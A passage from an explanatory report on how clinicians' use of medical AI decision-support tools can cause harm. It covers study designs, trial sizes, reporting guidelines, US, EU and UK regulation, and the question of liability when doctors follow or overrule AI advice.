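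It is easier to detect that the tool helps when it is right and harms when it is wrong than to detect its average effect. In the insulin example, the effect is +13.5 points when the advice is right and −15 points when it is wrong, a difference of 28.5 points. That difference is much larger than the average effect, so the study can detect it with relatively few decisions, provided that enough of them involve wrong advice.

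### Following sound advice to the patient

To detect sound-advice harm, the researchers need to know what happened after the doctor's decision. They should record the dose and checks the doctor ordered, the dose the nurse gave, whether the 3 a.m. check took place, and whether the patient's blood sugar fell too low. They should analyse the dose and the check together, because each may look harmless by itself.

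The risk also depends on how often doctors follow the advice. If they decide separately on the dose and the extra check, and accept each with probability θ, they follow exactly one of the two, leaving the plan incomplete, with probability 2θ(1 − θ). This is 18% at 90% adherence and 42% at 70%. A trial in a hospital where doctors are enthusiastic about the AI could therefore have less than half as many incomplete plans as an ordinary hospital would.

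Researchers can safely study partial adherence in simulated patients by carrying out none, some or all of the tool's recommendations and comparing the results. If incomplete plans are clearly dangerous, the company that makes the tool should present a dose and its accompanying check as a single order before any patient is at risk. Knowing how many of the recommendations clinicians usually follow would also help the company design recommendations that account for partial adherence.

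If the simulation finds no clear danger, the researchers could randomly assign each ward's doctors to see either a single order or two separate ones. They should then compare all the patients in one set of wards with all those in the other. Comparing patients by whether their doctors ordered the check would be misleading, because doctors probably skip it for patients who seem stable.

The hospital can then release the tool in stages:

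1. The tool runs in shadow mode while the researchers record what doctors do without it and test whether real notes change its recommendations.
2. A few wards use the tool while a specialist reviews every insulin order each day.
3. More wards start using it in random order, and the researchers compare patients' outcomes with those in wards that are still waiting.
4. The remaining wards get the tool, except for a few randomly chosen ones that continue without it for another year as a comparison.

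Even a fairly common harm takes many patients to detect. If 2% of patients normally have a severe episode of low blood sugar, a study needs about 3,800 patients with the tool and 3,800 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 3%. Patients in the same ward also tend to have similar outcomes, which increases the number needed. With 100 patients per ward and a correlation of only 0.01 between their outcomes, the total doubles to about 15,000 patients in 150 wards.

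The researchers should decide in advance what result would make them stop the trial. They should check outcomes at each hospital as well as overall, since the safety board in the kidney alert trial saw only combined results. Wards without the tool are still needed for comparison after the trial, because a rise in low blood sugar could come from sicker patients or a change in hospital meals rather than the tool.

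### Reporting guidelines

Two guidelines list what researchers should publish about such studies. DECIDE-AI covers the first small studies in which a tool affects real patients, such as the second stage of the insulin release. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) presents the guideline and compares this stage to the early trials of a new drug. The guideline has 17 AI-specific items and 10 general ones, agreed through a process involving 151 experts.

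Several of the items would help reveal interaction harm. Researchers should report how often users agreed with the AI, why they departed from its recommendations and whether it changed their minds. They should also report any harm, including indirect harm, and how users' performance changed with experience. Vasey and colleagues left out users' trust because there is no generally accepted way to measure it.

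DECIDE-AI makes a comparison group optional because early studies are usually too small to show whether a tool works. Omitting one is reasonable when a study aims to find practical problems, but not when it aims to rule out interaction harm. The guideline also covers only how studies are reported, so a badly designed study could follow every item.

*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) sets out CONSORT-AI, a guideline for reporting randomised trials of AI. It adds 14 items to CONSORT, the general guideline for reporting trials. Under CONSORT-AI, researchers should report which version of the AI they used, whether people helped to prepare or select its input, and how its output contributed to decisions. They should also report whether doctors used the output in ways that departed from the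 trial's plan. CONSORT-AI extends the 2010 version of CONSORT, which the *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025) has since replaced.

CONSORT-AI also calls for an analysis of the AI's performance errors, or an explanation of why there isn't one. This item could miss sound-advice harm, because the AI makes no error. The harm should still appear under the general item on harms, but only if the researchers have looked for it. Neither guideline calls for a record of what each clinician intended to do before seeing the advice, so the insulin study's report should also include its table of eight outcomes.

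### What each design can detect

| Study design | Sound-advice harm | Missed-error harm | Altered-answer harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone on stored cases | No | No, but it counts the errors that clinicians would have to catch | No |
| Tool alone, with and without clinicians' notes | No | No | Shows that the answer got worse, but not what clinicians do with it |
| Planted errors, with no unaided group | No | Shows how often clinicians accept errors, but not whether they would have done better alone | No |
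| Written cases or simulation, with and without the tool | Yes, if researchers judge the whole plan; no effects on real patients | Yes, but the rate at work may differ | Yes, if one group gets advice that takes account of its notes and another doesn't |
| Small study in real care | May find single examples | May find single examples | Only if researchers rerun the tool without the notes |
| Large randomised trial with patient outcomes | Yes, if it is common enough and benefits to other patients don't cancel it out; identifying it requires records of the first plan, the advice and the final treatment | Yes, under the same conditions | Yes, under the same conditions, if researchers also rerun the tool without the notes |
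| Incident reports | Rarely, because the advice looks correct | Sometimes, if someone notices the tool's mistake | Rarely, because nobody sees the answer the tool would have given |

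## What regulators require and who answers for the result

Regulators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom expect clinicians to check an AI tool's advice, but they rarely ask for evidence that clinicians catch its mistakes. Most requirements concern whether a clinician can understand the advice and reject it. Draft American guidance comes closest to a test for interaction harm, because it would have developers of some tools compare clinicians who use the tool with clinicians who don't.

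### American software that escapes review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including a lot of medical software. A 2016 law exempts decision-support software that meets four conditions, which the agency interprets in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

- The software doesn't analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings.
- It works with ordinary medical information, such as diagnoses and single test results.
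- It supports a health professional's judgement instead of replacing or directing it.
- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, and that the software point out missing or unexpected patient data. Software for urgent decisions can't meet this condition because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review its advice. A tool that estimates a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack can therefore avoid FDA review, while one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours is subject to it.

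The agency gives automation bias as a reason for these limits but expects developers to test the software with users only "in some cases". A developer can qualify by giving clinicians the information they need to catch errors, without measuring whether they do. The medical students in Lyell and colleagues' experiment had a drug reference available and still missed most of the unsuitable drugs that the software failed to flag.

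Giving clinicians more information also does little to prevent harm from correct advice. The agency's list of exempt software includes warnings about drug combinations, and the Pennsylvania trial showed that a correct warning can delay urgent treatment. The warning in that trial blocked the order, though, so it might not qualify for the exemption.

The 2026 guidance also loosened the rules by letting software recommend a single option when only one is clinically appropriate. The FDA will not enforce its device requirements for such software if it meets the other conditions. The law firm Sheppard Mullin, in *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026), calls the agency's recent changes "a significant shift". The FDA also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software in January, the same week it issued the 2026 document.

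### AI that counts as a medical device

Software that reads mammograms or recommends urgent treatment doesn't qualify for the exemption. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) proposes recommendations for AI of this kind. They draw on ten principles of good machine learning practice that the American, Canadian and British regulators published together in 2021. The seventh is to focus on the performance of the human-AI team instead of the model in isolation, but it has no legal force and doesn't specify a test.

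Under the draft guidance, developers would apply this principle by checking whether the intended user did at least as well with the device as "alone or with another device". For software that helps clinicians interpret medical images, the main evidence is usually a reader study, in which clinicians judge images with and without the AI. Many experiments with planted errors lack this comparison with unaided performance.

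A tool could still pass a reader study and cause interaction harm, because gains in some cases can hide losses in others. The FDA recommends reporting results separately by patients' sex, age, race and disease, and sometimes by the user's skill. Its list doesn't include separate results for cases where the AI was wrong, which would show how many of the AI's errors clinicians caught.

Comparing a new tool with an older one is weaker still. If clinicians do slightly worse with the older tool than with no tool, a new tool could match the older one and still be worse than none. Radiologists used computer-aided detection for years before Lehman and colleagues found that it brought no measurable improvement.

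The agency also acknowledges in the draft that users of complex models may be unable to "easily and independently verify" whether a recommendation is appropriate. That is hard to reconcile with an exemption that depends on independent review. The two documents are consistent only because a description of the algorithm's methods and data can count as the basis for a recommendation. A doctor could read such a description carefully and still not know that a particular recommendation is wrong.

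For complex tools, the agency suggests a small clinical study that records how users interpreted the output and what they did next. Such a study could reveal cases where sound advice still led to harm, but the agency presents it as only one option. Developers can also plan to monitor changes in users' behaviour after a tool goes on sale, but the agency generally doesn't require such a plan for devices that reach the market through its 510(k) route, which is for products similar to existing ones. A gradual decline in how often clinicians check the output might therefore go unmeasured.

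These recommendations were still a draft in October 2026, and they wouldn't be binding even in final form. Taylor (2026) reported that month in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising them was a priority for the coming year. The agency finished a related document on human factors, the study of how people use equipment, according to Lenz (2026) in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*. Human factors tests look for user mistakes that could cause serious harm. A developer could plant wrong advice in such a test and count how often users followed it.

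Rules for chatbots are at an earlier stage. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The law firm Katten reports that the agency would expect more of tools that act more independently or influence more serious decisions. Before going on sale, a tool would go through a "competency assessment" inspired by the training of doctors, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. Because the benchmark tests would check the chatbot on its own, harm that occurs when a clinician's opinion changes the chatbot's answer would be detected only if the clinical stage included clinicians' opinions in the chatbot's input.

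### Europe and Britain

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices, so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, overrule the output and stop the system. Article 26(2) requires organisations that use such systems, including hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

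These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

Article 14 concerns what the overseer is able to do. A hospital could appoint trained staff with full authority to overrule a tool, and those staff could still accept every wrong recommendation it made. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, recommends dashboards that explain the AI's output and formal procedures for overriding it. The procedures may help clinicians who already suspect a mistake. The dashboards are less promising, because in several of the experiments described earlier, explanations did little to help people recognise bad advice.

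Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act and regulates medical AI mainly as a device. NHS England and the regulators prefer AI that supports a clinician to AI that replaces one, according to *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025). The British device regulator, the MHRA, helped write the principle on team performance, which sets no minimum for how many errors clinicians must catch. In October 2026, American and British officials were still discussing how to regulate generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

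| Rule or policy | Status in late 2026 | Is the clinician's ability to question the advice covered? | Is evidence that clinicians catch errors required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on exempt decision support | Final; interprets a binding law | Yes, through review of the basis for the advice | No, and user testing is expected only in some cases |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Draft; not binding | Yes, through tests of whether users understand the output | Partly: comparisons with and without the tool for some devices, but no separate result for wrong advice |
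| Good machine learning practice, principle 7 | Voluntary | Not specifically | No, only a general focus on team performance |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law; duties for high-risk systems postponed | Yes, including the power to overrule or stop the system | No |
| UK policy | Device rules in force; generative AI framework in development | Yes, through a preference for leaving decisions to clinicians | No specific standard |

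### Whether a clinician can be the failsafe

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) argues that this reliance on clinicians moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. In its example, a specialist doing a thyroid ultrasound sees what looks like a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If the doctor accepts the flag, the patient could receive unnecessary and possibly harmful care. To overrule it, the doctor has to document the reasons and reassure the patient. If the AI then turns out to be right, the patient's treatment has been delayed and the doctor may be liable.

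Toro-Tobon and colleagues point out that doctors already work at the limits of their time and attention and often can't see how the algorithm reached its answer. Making their approval the last step before treatment nevertheless makes them the "final guarantors" of the system's safety. A developer could then release a tool with known weaknesses and blame the approving doctor for each error that reaches a patient.

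*Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh et al., 2026) similarly argues that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce human oversight to a quick approval, making it "symbolic rather than substantive".

The experiments support the claim that doctors are not a failsafe. Even in the favourable conditions of the Imperial simulation, physicians let through about one unsafe dose in six. Suppose a tool makes 100,000 recommendations, of which 500 are unsafe. A developer who assumes that doctors will stop 95% of the unsafe ones would expect 25 to get through. At the simulation's rate of 83%, 85 would get through, and if doctors stopped only half, 250 would. Regulators could reduce this problem by asking developers to state what share of unsafe recommendations they expect doctors to stop and to provide evidence for that figure.

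But doctors who miss one error in six still stop the other five. The argument is a good reason not to rely on doctors to catch every error, and a much weaker reason to drop their checks.

Demanding more evidence can also harm patients if it delays a useful tool. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), warns that poorly designed rules could keep beneficial tools from patients. The Chamber represents companies that make such tools, but care without AI does cause a lot of harm. If the drop in treatment errors in the first Penda study is real, about 8,000 more visits in every 100,000 would involve a treatment error without the tool, although many of those errors are minor.

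This is a strong argument for letting hospitals use promising tools while researchers study them, but a weaker one for skipping the studies, because nobody could have known that the tool helped at Penda without a comparison group. The staged release described earlier would provide a comparison group and delay the benefit only for the wards that wait.

Some advocates of AI draw the opposite conclusion from doctors' failure to catch errors. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* describes an article whose authors include the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel. They argue that keeping humans in the loop may eventually make care worse, because AI alone could outperform doctors, whether or not they use AI. Results from written cases give this some support, but as *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?*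 (2026) acknowledges, such studies don't reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice.

Removing the doctor would also meet resistance. In a survey that EMARKETER cites, 99% of physicians wanted to keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. Patients may agree, since 92.3% of those in an international survey reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* considered oversight by an endoscopist necessary. Neither survey shows that oversight makes care safer, but a health service that ignored these views could lose patients' trust.

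Others want to make the doctor's check more effective. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a proposal that clinicians need knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. These conditions seem necessary, and a hospital can check whether it meets them. They may not be enough, because the physicians in the Imperial simulation had time and authority and still missed some very large errors.

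### Blame for following the AI and for overruling it

A doctor may be held responsible for verifying the output of a decision-support tool, according to *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine*. A hospital that introduces an unsafe tool or trains its staff badly may share liability, as may the developer of a flawed system. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that, in practice, clinicians in Britain and the EU still carry legal risk that manufacturers often disclaim.

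Lawton and colleagues call a clinician in this position a "liability sink", by analogy with a heat sink, which draws heat away from other parts of a machine. The clinician absorbs blame for choices that other people made when they designed or bought the tool.

The Shared CAIRE project at the University of York studied how different forms of AI advice affect doctors. Clinicians held mock consultations with actors about whether a patient should start insulin or have a caesarean. They used three of six versions of a convincing imitation AI tool, ranging from one that displayed information to one that gave firm recommendations. Other clinicians then read the transcripts and judged whether the decisions were appropriate. English courts ask a similar question in negligence cases, where a doctor's defence often depends on whether responsible colleagues would have done the same.

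Both the clinicians and the actors worried about what would happen when the doctor and the AI disagreed. Lawton and colleagues also found "universal agreement" that the clinician would be liable whatever happened. This is evidence of what people believe rather than how courts would rule, but it matters because doctors act on the liability they expect. The project's funder, the MPS Foundation, belongs to an organisation that defends doctors against legal claims, so it has an interest in the subject.

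Fear of blame could lead a doctor in the thyroid example to order the biopsy despite thinking the flag is wrong, as McLaughlin and Spiess's model predicts. It could also lead doctors not to use the tool at all, which Lawton and colleagues consider the greatest threat to the adoption of AI in healthcare. Their patients would then lose whatever benefit the tool offered.

Researchers can use mock juries to test whether doctors are right to fear being blamed for overruling AI. They could describe the same missed cancer to every juror but randomly vary whether the AI had flagged it, had missed it too or wasn't used. If jurors blamed the doctor more when the AI had flagged the cancer than when there was no AI, overruling it would carry an extra legal risk. If they blamed the doctor less when the AI had missed it too, agreeing with the AI would offer some protection. A second set of cases, in which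 a doctor harmed a patient by following wrong advice, would show whether following the AI is legally safer.

Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that American healthcare providers want the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The providers argue that developers are best able to evaluate their own products. An FDA requirement would not by itself protect doctors from lawsuits, because the FDA decides what developers must show before selling a device, while courts decide who pays for an injury. Wanting the final say over a decision is also in some tension with wanting someone else to answer for it.

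*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* proposes dividing the responsibility. Developers would answer for stating a tool's purpose and limits and for testing updates; hospitals for local evaluation, training and monitoring; and clinicians for interpreting the output for each patient. This is fairer than holding the clinician solely responsible, because clinicians usually can't inspect the training data or notice that an update has made the tool worse.

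Responsibility for harm that follows sound advice is hard to assign even under this division. In the hypothetical case, the software's advice was correct, and the doctor made the mistake of adding drug B without stopping drug A. But each doctor might make that mistake only once, while the developer or hospital could see from its records that many doctors were making it. A developer or hospital that had those records and kept presenting the switch as two separate steps should share the blame for the next patient who collapsed.
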